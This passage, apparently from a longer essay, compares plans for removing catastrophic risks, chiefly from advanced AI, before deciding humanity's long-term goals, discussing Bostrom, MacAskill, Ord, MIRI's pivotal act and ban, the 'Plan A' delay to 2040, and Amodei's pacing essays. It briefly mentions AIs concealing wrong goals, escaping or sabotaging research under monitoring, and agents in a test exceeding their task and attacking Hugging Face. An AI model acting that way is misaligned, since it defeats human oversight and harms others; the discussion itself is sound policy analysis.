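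Robin Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's main example, a counterfactual history. In it, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban research in nuclear physics, or try to eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current. If they failed, civil wars with nuclear weapons might end only when nobody could find the parts for another bomb.

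Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world first changed in certain ways. At present, governments have limited ability to stop individuals from committing highly illegal acts, and countries have limited ability to solve their most serious problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

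Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon each year. In a population of eight billion, that is 800 people. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack near 1%, the police would have to stop all but about one attempt in 80,000. Dissuading half of the would-be attackers would barely help, since the police would still have to stop all but about one in 40,000. The threat of punishment would not deter attackers who expect to die.

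The Next Web (2019) lists four ways Bostrom considers of making a vulnerable world safer: restricting technological development, avoiding a large population with the usual range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. The first two look hard to achieve on the scale required. Bostrom argues that general protection in a world of fast innovation requires both the policing and the global governance. Even with good policing in most countries, attackers might be able to work in the others, and a treaty would not be enough if no government could find them.

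Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He uses this extreme case to show how much control might be needed if the weapon were easy enough to make, and doesn't present it as an attractive society.

The main objection is that such a system could make tyranny permanent. A government that can stop every small group from building a bomb can also stop them from organising against it. If it governs the whole world, there is no foreign rival to defeat it and nowhere for refugees to go. Ord counts a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, so removing the hazard this way could cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent.

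The acceptable risk of permanent tyranny depends on what the system prevents. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a technology that would cause an existential catastrophe, and global policing would remove nine tenths of that danger. The system would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were below about 9%. But Bostrom's definition of devastation is much broader than existential catastrophe. It includes any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. Humanity might recover from many such disasters. If only one in ten were permanent, the acceptable risk of tyranny would fall to about 0.9%, counting only permanent losses. Preventing the deaths in the other nine would still matter a great deal, but it is a poor reason to risk a permanent loss.

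Bostrom claims only that it would be "unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident" that the hypothesis is false. He says that the argument provides a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He also recognises that stronger surveillance and global governance have their own dangers, including oppression.

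One compromise is to build the capacity for total surveillance but switch it on only if a dangerous technology appears. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and giving officials only the information they need. But those safeguards would have to last as long as the system did. If they had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, they would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

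## Whether the positive goal can wait

The villagers can drain the reservoir before they decide whether to plant barley or orchards. Ord thinks that humanity can likewise make itself safe before it works out which future would be best. Both plans rely on the seventh premise, that the choice of goal can wait and that the cleanup won't determine it. The premise's main critics are the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. They expect that even if humanity survives, it will probably fall far short of the best future open to it, and that events this century may determine how far short.

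### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out a simple model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Let S, for surviving, be the chance that nothing happens this century to make the future nearly worthless. Let F, for flourishing, be the expected value of the future if humanity gets through. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means so good that there is only one chance in 10,000 of doing better. The expected value of the future is then roughly

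S × F.

If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the future is worth 0.08. Making survival certain would raise that to 0.10, while doubling F would raise it to 0.16.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses the same two figures and says they are close to his own views. With them, removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the value of a best feasible future, and making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. The ratio depends heavily on the starting figures:

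| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell favour a ratio of about 100. MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely. But the gains from survival and flourishing are equal only when S equals F, so if F is 10%, the chance of catastrophe would have to be close to 90% for the argument to fail. At a 50% chance of survival, the gain from flourishing would still be nine times as large.

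F is harder to defend than S. Someone who accepts the argument that value has an upper limit that any flourishing society would come close to might put F at 0.9. With S at 0.8, survival would then be more than twice as large a problem as flourishing.

The multiplication may also overstate the gain from survival, because a world that needs saving may not have a very good future. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and an F of 10%, as before. But 95% of the risk comes from the badly run world, so a future saved from catastrophe has an average F of only 1.9%. Making survival certain would add 0.0038 instead of 0.02.

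A commenter on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) suggests that a dangerous world might have the better future, because competition between companies and between countries has driven a great deal of progress as well as making the world more dangerous. MacAskill largely agrees about the past but doubts that it is much of a guide to a world with advanced AI. He says he is torn about how centralised such a world should be.

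Another civilisation might also take humanity's place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill gives better than even odds that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals didn't. He gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems. This discount is speculative, and it doesn't apply to a permanent human dictatorship, because humans would still be there and no other civilisation would replace them.

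Besides scale, MacAskill and Trammell compare problems by neglectedness (how little other people are doing about a problem) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Forethought expects survival to attract far more attention than the positive goal, because most people badly want not to die, while hardly anyone feels as strongly about whether their distant descendants will make a subtle moral mistake. The US government values a life at around $10 million when it assesses safety measures. At that value, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all.

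The two authors guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel. With a scale ratio of 100, their figures taken literally put flourishing ahead by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They claim only that it is at least roughly as important, probably because they trust the tractability figure least. A single company or charity can stockpile protective equipment, but rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems need governments to agree. MacAskill and Trammell answer that AI safety once looked hopeless to them too, but became tractable after people did the groundwork. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks whether that work has made anyone safer, which is a fair question because much of their evidence is that dozens of good organisations now work on the problem.

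### Room for improvement and room for delay

Even if F is very low, people might be able to raise it just as well later. The model compares how much each factor could improve but doesn't include the order of the work. A small extension adds the order, using invented numbers except for the 0.8 and the 0.1.

Suppose people have time for one large project before the danger passes. They can make survival certain, or they can double F and face the danger unprotected. If they choose survival, there is a chance w that they can still double F afterwards. The two plans are worth

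survival first: 0.1 + 0.1w

flourishing first: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Survival should come first if w is above 60%. If the second project could raise F to 1, the threshold would be 78%. If it could raise F by less than a quarter, survival should come first whatever w is.

However large the possible improvement, the threshold never goes above 80%, which is the chance of surviving unprotected. People are comparing the chance of surviving if they neglect safety with the chance that the future stays open to improvement if they neglect everything else. A ratio of 36 therefore doesn't show that flourishing should come first, and the level of danger matters more. In the last row of the table, survival is already 99% likely and the threshold for a complete solution is about 99%. For someone with those figures, even a slight risk of losing the chance to improve the future would be a reason to work on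 protecting that chance first.

Another reader of Forethought's newsletter makes the same point without the algebra, arguing that when the next few years look unusually dangerous, people should focus on survival until the danger falls. MacAskill agrees, but only if the less urgent work will get enough attention later, and he thinks people generally overstate the case for waiting.

Some of the work he has in mind can wait longer than the rest. How to govern distant star systems will become a practical question only well into a period of rapid AI progress. By then, AI systems could do much of the thinking, and early proposals may turn out to be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think this often calls for a large discount on the value of early work, although work can still be worth doing after a 90% discount. Preventing a small group from using AI to stage a military coup can't wait in the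 same way, because a successful coup might leave nobody able to object.

The cleanup is also worth more than S alone indicates. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* points out that surviving this century isn't the same as existential security. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and then a 50% chance of surviving the longer future. Permanent safety would raise the total chance of survival from 40% to 100%, and the scale ratio in MacAskill's example would fall from 36 to 6.

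MacAskill replies that danger in later centuries lowers the value of surviving this century and the value of flourishing by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. That is correct, but a cleanup-first plan aims at permanent safety, which his model assumes nobody can influence. He adds that if people can influence it, the methods would probably look more like work on flourishing, such as making human decisions wiser. Some of the same work would then serve both aims, and their order would matter less.

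Starting with survival also has a political advantage. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* notes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures should last forever. A group that insisted on settling those questions early might try to impose its answers.

### How the cleanup can decide what follows

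Whether the goal can wait depends largely on w, which many people assume is high. They argue that the effects of people's actions eventually fade, except for extinction. Because empires, religions and constitutions have come and gone, they expect future generations to have plenty of chances to correct earlier mistakes.

MacAskill answers that later events can depend on the path that led to them. He looks for effects that could easily have gone differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the future's expected value. In the past, rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't build institutions that kept following their wishes. In Forethought's account, advanced AI could remove all three limits. A world government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and store copies of the system in several places.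 It could periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Medicine might keep the same leaders alive indefinitely, and people able to design their successors could make sure they approved of the regime.

A cleanup can give people a motive and the means to do this, as global policing against home-made weapons would. In the valley, the villagers might give the foreman control of the sluice gates and the grain store for ten years, because the work needs someone who can act quickly. When the ten years ended, he would still decide who got water and food, so few people would dare to vote against him.

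A permanent regime can develop without anyone planning it. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The outcome depends on whether each term is safer than the last. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in every term, they would have only a 35% chance of completing ten terms, which would total over 10,000 years. If that risk started at 10% and halved with each term, they would have about an 81% chance of ruling forever.

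Lasting influence can be benign. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have had it, if the United States leads in advanced AI and builds the constitution's liberal ideals into the institutions that follow. But he also lists rulers who tried to make their beliefs permanent by killing those who disagreed, including Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade against the Cathars, Stalin, and Pol Pot. People who could entrench their values more easily would probably be at least as tempted to try.

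There are two reasons for doubt. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that an AI system with fixed values would keep learning about the world, and that new evidence could gradually change what its concepts meant to it. MacAskill's third condition is also harder to satisfy than the first two. The choice between two foremen might settle the valley's water rights for centuries, but the villagers have no reason to delay the draining over it unless they can tell which foreman would make better rules.

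MacAskill's own estimate doesn't settle the order either. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, and thinks most of this reduction will come from things other than extinction or AI takeover. If we crudely treat this as a one-in-three chance that everything gets decided this century, w would be about 67%. That is above the 60% threshold for a project that doubles F, but below the 78% threshold for one that makes the future as good as possible. If the cleanup took several centuries, w would presumably be lower.

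People can raise w by how they carry out the cleanup. Forethought suggests that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban claims to resources in space. The villagers could give the foreman control of the sluice gates but not the grain store, and end his powers after two years unless they vote to extend them. Such limits may slow the work, but without them the village gives up some of its later freedom.

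### Viatopia

Planning for a good future is also risky, because the plan may be wrong. MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that writers since Plato have described ideal societies that now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about any that we design. He also rejects the opposite approach, solving the most urgent problem and then the next. During a rapid transition to advanced AI, many huge problems would arise at once, and people couldn't use that approach alone to decide whether to speed up to cure diseases or slow down to become wiser.

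MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that an education will help. His provisional list of what would help a society includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments prevail over time. Ord's "long reflection" is one version of the idea.

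Viatopia includes much of what existential security requires, but it is a different target. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines it as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A perfectly safe society whose future would be only 10% as good as possible falls far short of this. A society with a 40% chance of extinction would qualify if its future would otherwise be 90% as good as possible, since 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54. MacAskill's definition allows this second society, though he surely wouldn't recommend it, since his list includes very low catastrophic risk.

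The commenter David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. This is easy to answer for items on the list such as more knowledge and less war, which help nearly every plan for the future. It is harder to answer for the items about debate and reflection. Another commenter, Wei Dai, notes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't arrange for the better ones to win without first settling part of that disagreement. He thinks this may require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy at all. Mathers also points out that the list doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. This omission is strange because MacAskill elsewhere treats concentrated power as one of the main ways the future could become fixed.

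The choice of a final goal can probably wait, as Ord says, and viatopia is partly an argument for postponing it. But the distribution of power, and the ability to change course later, need attention during the cleanup. The villagers can safely wait ten years to choose between barley and orchards, but not to decide who will control the water.

### Which losses count as catastrophes

Some ethical questions come up even earlier, because people need the answers to decide which hazards to remove first. A review of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this objection in detail. Suppose one hazard has a 3% chance of causing extinction, another has a 1% chance of causing a permanent dystopia, and there is time to remove only one. If a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the dystopia −1, removing the first hazard adds 0.03 in expected value and removing the second adds 0.02. If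 the dystopia is worth −3, removing the second adds 0.04, so it should come first.

Ethical theories differ by far more than this. According to the *procreation asymmetry*, creating a happy life adds no value, but creating a miserable one makes things worse. Some who accept it conclude that a peaceful extinction would be good, because it would prevent all future miserable lives, and the happy lives it also prevented would have added no value. They would still regard a permanent dystopia as terrible. The reviewer therefore expects wider agreement about preventing dystopia than about preventing extinction. He also thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other sources.

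A second principle is that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If people deflect an asteroid that would have sterilised the Earth, they are in a sense responsible for all the lives that follow, including those not worth living. Someone who applies the principle strictly might think it wrong to deflect the asteroid. Many would reject the principle for that reason, but the reviewer argues that the principle could at least make deflecting the asteroid less important.

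Ord's first reply is that humanity might one day relieve the suffering of aliens, which would justify surviving even if the asymmetry is correct. The reviewer objects that this would mean creating miserable lives when there is only a chance that such aliens exist and that we could help them. Ord's second reply is that if humanity survives and later becomes confident that the asymmetry is right, it can still choose to end peacefully, whereas extinction can't be undone. This is a strong argument as long as the choice remains available, but survival could also lead to a permanent dystopia that the people in it might have no way to end.

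A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* raises the same worry without relying on the asymmetry. Most wild animals may have bad lives, and future people might create huge numbers of digital minds to use, without knowing whether those minds suffer. Survival would then be good only if humanity solved those problems. MacAskill thinks wild animals will matter little in the long run, since the Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use far more of it than animals can. That makes the treatment of digital minds much more important. Another commenter warns that giving digital minds rights to protect them could leave humans so outnumbered that humans would immediately lose control.

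MacAskill counts futures full of suffering under F, and he and Trammell assume that F is positive overall. F can be positive even if some possible futures are terrible. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 90% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.8, so that F is 0.1. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would still add 0.02, but it would also raise the chance of the terrible future from 8% to 10%. Leaving survival at 80% and replacing the terrible future with an empty one would add 0.064, more than three times as much.

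For someone who gives suffering three times as much weight, F would be −0.06, so making humanity more likely to survive would make things worse. By that weighting, a cleanup that only improved survival would not help until the chance of the terrible future fell from 10% to below about 7.7%.

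## Proposed plans that put hazard removal first

The most detailed plans for humanity to remove catastrophic hazards first concern advanced AI. They differ on how long the removal should take, how anyone would know it was finished, and who should be in charge until then.

### Ord's three steps

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold a *long reflection* on what kind of future would be best, and only then work to achieve its potential. The plan covers all existential risks, and its means range from research on particular dangers to better international institutions. Ord sets no deadline and puts no single authority in charge.

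A long reflection would sacrifice little by cosmic standards. At Ord's rate of galaxy loss, about one galaxy in five million would move out of reach over a thousand years. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime. Ord asks that people be confident about the general direction, though not that they settle every ethical question, before they take a step that could lock in much of the future. Under the same rule, villagers could plant whatever they liked each spring but wouldn't yet build houses on the best soil.

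The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a powerful world government could hold everyone back for that long. Advanced AI raises a more pressing problem, because it may leave no time to reflect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in an interview that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If he is right, people may make the choices that permanently determine the future within a few years, long before they reach existential security.

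Even a slower transition could happen too fast for people to think it through. Kokotajlo imagines AIs in the 2030s that think 100 times as fast as people, so a year of human debate would give each of them a century to think. AI advisers could help people reflect faster, but whoever trained the advisers would influence the result.

Ord can reply that dangerous AI is one of the hazards, so controlling it is part of the first step. That makes his order consistent, but humanity would have to stop anyone from building unsafe superintelligence for as long as the reflection lasted. The other plans are mostly attempts to solve that problem.

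### A limited AI to end the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a plan in 2017 with its steps in much the same order. MIRI (2017) argued that people know very little about what the best long-run future looks like, and that rushing to lock in an answer would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. It argued that humanity therefore needs a stable period to think, much like Ord's long reflection or MacAskill's viatopia, but can't have one while artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, might cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades. MIRI concluded that ending this "acute risk period" had to come first.

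MIRI proposed that a careful project build an early AGI and use it to automate a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. These would enable what people at MIRI call a *pivotal act*, one that changes the situation so much that no other project can soon cause a catastrophe with unsafe AI. MIRI gave no timetable, but the project would need a large lead to finish before a less careful one built AGI. Because whoever ran the project would hold enormous power, MIRI wanted it to have trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. It believed that no existing project met all its conditions.

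MIRI thought a limited system would be easier to make safe for several reasons. It expected alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, to be very hard, and each extra capability to make it considerably harder. It also wanted developers to be able to explain the purpose of every part of the system's advanced reasoning, which is more realistic for a few known tasks than for a machine that can do anything. Most importantly, the project could leave the full alignment problem for the stable period, because a system that only had to complete some engineering work wouldn't need a correct theory of what is good for humanity.

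The task must still be big enough to end the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that nobody had found a pivotal act that a weak, safe AI could perform. An AI that can stop every other project can probably do many other things, so limiting its task may offer less protection than it seems to.

### Critch's objections to pivotal acts

In his 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected to plans in which one team uses safe AGI to forcibly shut down everyone else's projects, even if they do so without violence. He argued that such an intention does damage long before anyone can carry it out, because other laboratories and governments have good reason to distrust an organisation that plans to overpower them. They may respond by racing it to AGI.

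The effect needn't be large to ruin the plan. Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe if nobody attempts a pivotal act, while a team that is ready to attempt one has an 80% chance of success. If the rivals' reaction adds a 12.5% chance of catastrophe before the team is ready, humanity's chance falls to 0.875 × 0.8, or 70%, the same as if nobody had attempted the act.

Critch also objected that even if the world must somehow stop dangerous AI projects, a single team doesn't have to do it. A laboratory with a powerful system could instead show governments what the system can do and help them regulate the technology. Critch thinks it matters who stops these projects, because a public authority can have a legitimacy that a private company lacks.

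One reply is that a pivotal act needn't be the work of one company. The 2017 plan allowed for anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration. A multinational collaboration, if one existed, would answer the objection about legitimacy, but a company acting alone can't claim the same authority. A second reply is that governments wouldn't act in time, so the realistic alternative to a pivotal act was catastrophe. MIRI later became less sure of this forecast about governments.

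### From a limited AI to a worldwide ban

By December 2020, MIRI's leaders judged that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI explained why it was now prioritising an international halt. It had lost most of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the public and politicians more willing to discuss extinction than it had expected. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

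If governments weren't ready to stop, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous projects later. This would keep the option of stopping open, but it would help only if governments recognised the danger in time to use it.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for a ban to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The hazard they want to prevent is superintelligence built by anyone with present methods. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 13* calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced a draft agreement in November 2025, says a halt might have to last decades.

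A ban alone keeps people from making the danger worse, but the knowledge of how to build AI remains and keeps improving, which leaves humanity in the position of Bostrom's rocket hovering in midair. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page on the book's website. They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or that somebody would get around the ban. They also think a permanent halt would be a poor choice even if it were possible, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars.

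The hazard itself would be removed during the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology can make future researchers so much more intelligent that they can build a safe superintelligence on the first attempt. The 2024 statement adds that regulators would find it very hard to tell when AI had become safe enough to continue, but that success in enhancing human minds would be easier to recognise.

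However, smarter people might not be more careful. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one of its authors points out that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. He also doubts that the whole population could become much more intelligent in less than about 40 years, because most people would first have to see a generation of enhanced children grow up. A critic replies that most enhanced people would probably want to stop those who were racing, and might think of options nobody has considered.

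The proposals give power to different countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, creates an international agency under a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions need only a majority. In MIRI's later draft, as described in its *Summary* (2026), the council at first consists of only the United States and China, and both must agree. Neither superpower could be outvoted, which makes the agreement easier for them to accept. Other countries would have much less say, even though the matter affects them just as much.

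Both drafts would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations, except in special cases. By 2025, about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had used over ten times that much, so companies could no longer train new general models on that scale. People could keep using today's applications. The drafts also restrict research that might make smaller training runs dangerous, and they require countries to let inspectors monitor large collections of AI chips. Monitoring chips would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's global policing of individuals, though the drafts would limit what some scientists could study.

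A country could leave MIRI's agreement with 12 months' notice, but during that year the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. If a country or company tried to build it anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take limited cyber or military action. Inspection and talks are meant to make this unnecessary, but the threat of force has the same difficulty as Russell's.

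MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and then warn each other before major training runs. They would test verification methods together before accepting binding limits. Each side would concede a little at a time, as under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

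### Waiting until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years. Without their intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. *AI 2040* calls the delay "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* reported that the authors were worried about mass unemployment and the concentration of power as well as loss of control over AI.

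The two governments begin by finding almost all the world's AI chips and moving them into data centres that each side can inspect. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes the next steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the early 2030s, companies in both countries build better AIs under a shared limit on capabilities, which the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in secure data centres, watch everything they do and set them to work on alignment.

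Under the deal, each country regulates its own companies while the others check. Neither government has to trust the other, and there is no global regulator. One reader of the announcement doubts it would last, because a government that believed superintelligence was coming would probably take over the companies itself. If so, the plan would give the two governments far more power than intended.

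Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two:

- *The deal might collapse.* The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and even the longer-lived nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia ran out in 2026.
- *Someone might cheat.* The authors estimate that a government could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.
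- *Technology would improve.* If a university's computers became powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough.

He adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue during the delay.

A failed deal could also leave the world in more danger than before. Countries would have kept building data centres during the delay, so they might return to the race with 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo therefore wants them to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. They probably wouldn't, because each would be afraid to go first.

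The cleanup ends when researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, which the authors guess might be around 2040. People then give the AIs final control over the most dangerous decisions, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, but continue to make ordinary policy themselves. The date is only a target. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue, although each extra year adds to the risks on Alexander's list.

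One critic in the online discussion fears that researchers will discover an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and he would forbid them to share new ideas. One author replies that Plan A already includes measures to slow such research, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. But he also says that "Plan S", a full shutdown lasting decades, might be even better.

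The authors give their proposal, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of adoption. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it goes ahead, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 50%, roughly in line with his view that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn against people. If adoption were certain, the plan would cut the risk by 35 percentage points. A 20% chance of adoption would cut it by seven points, and a 5% chance by less than two.

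### Slowing down for a year or two

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a much smaller delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two main reasons. AI was beginning to help build its own successors, and in a recent test OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their task and attacked the company Hugging Face. He believed that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

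Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, then coordinate with other companies in democratic countries, and finally support agreements with authoritarian governments. He didn't ask them to stop training models. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he listed several levels of international agreement, from bans on plainly dangerous uses to a broad slowdown or temporary pause. He thought a slowdown or pause was unlikely soon because it would be hard to verify. Companies would therefore keep most of the power, though under closer supervision.

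The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted tighter restrictions on chip sales to China and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

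On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with a more specific commitment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the first essay to advising a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison. He supposes that reaching the most dangerous level might take as many as six more generations of models, and even then the waiting periods would total only 12 weeks.

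Amodei calls the commitment an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also proposes principles for legislation. But in the second essay Amodei still opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

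The AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time safety needs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate a deal, and to resume slowly if China refuses.

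Much of this dispute depends on how fast research can reduce the risk. If the risk is 20% today and halves each year, it will be 5% after two years, and a short delay is well worth it. If it falls by 5% a year, it will still be about 18% after two years. Bostrom's case for only a brief pause relies on a burst of rapid progress. Amodei expects studying current models to provide almost endless insight. Kokotajlo warns that the worst failures may stay hidden, because a clever AI with the wrong goals could conceal them until it no longer needed to.

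### Where each plan could fail

Each plan depends on all seven premises to some extent, but a different one matters most in most cases.

| Plan | Time allowed | Cleanup is finished when | Premise it relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's three steps | No fixed limit | Existential risk is low and will stay low | 7, that the goal can wait |
| Limited AI | Until a careless rival is ready | No other project can soon cause a catastrophe with AI | 4, that the cleanup is safer than the hazard |
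| Worldwide ban | Probably decades | People are able to build a safe superintelligence | 5, that the hazards stay removed |
| Delay to 2040 | About a decade, longer if necessary | Researchers are very sure that AIs are aligned | 4, that the cleanup is safer than the hazard |
| Brief slowdown | A year or two | Companies have made their models safe and evaluators confirm it | 3, that waiting costs less than it saves |

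The plans largely agree on the first two premises, that the loss would be irreversible and that the future would be long. Amodei's examples also include damage that people could repair, such as economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Damage of that kind justifies precautions but not a long wait.

The third premise matters most for Amodei because he thinks delay would do serious harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that harm and still favour a long ban because they think catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods.

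Both the limited AI and the delay to 2040 rely on the fourth premise, because they use powerful AI to remove the danger from AI. The 2017 plan depended on developers understanding their system well enough to trust it. Under Plan A, people could use AIs they didn't fully trust, as long as the AIs couldn't escape or sabotage the research. That seems a more realistic requirement for systems at the level of human experts. But nobody expects it to work for superintelligence, so the researchers would have to solve alignment before going further.

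The fifth premise is hardest for the ban to meet, because the ban would have to last so long. If an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten years, 60% of surviving 25 and 36% of surviving 50. At 5% a year, the chances are 60%, 28% and 8%. A ten-year agreement is more likely to last its full term, but it helps only if ten years is enough to finish the work.

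The sixth premise is hard to satisfy whenever a plan requires stopping people who haven't agreed to stop. A secret or unilateral pivotal act violates it most clearly, and a ban backed by force could violate it too. Ord's plan avoids the problem mainly by leaving open how humanity would restrain those who refuse to cooperate.

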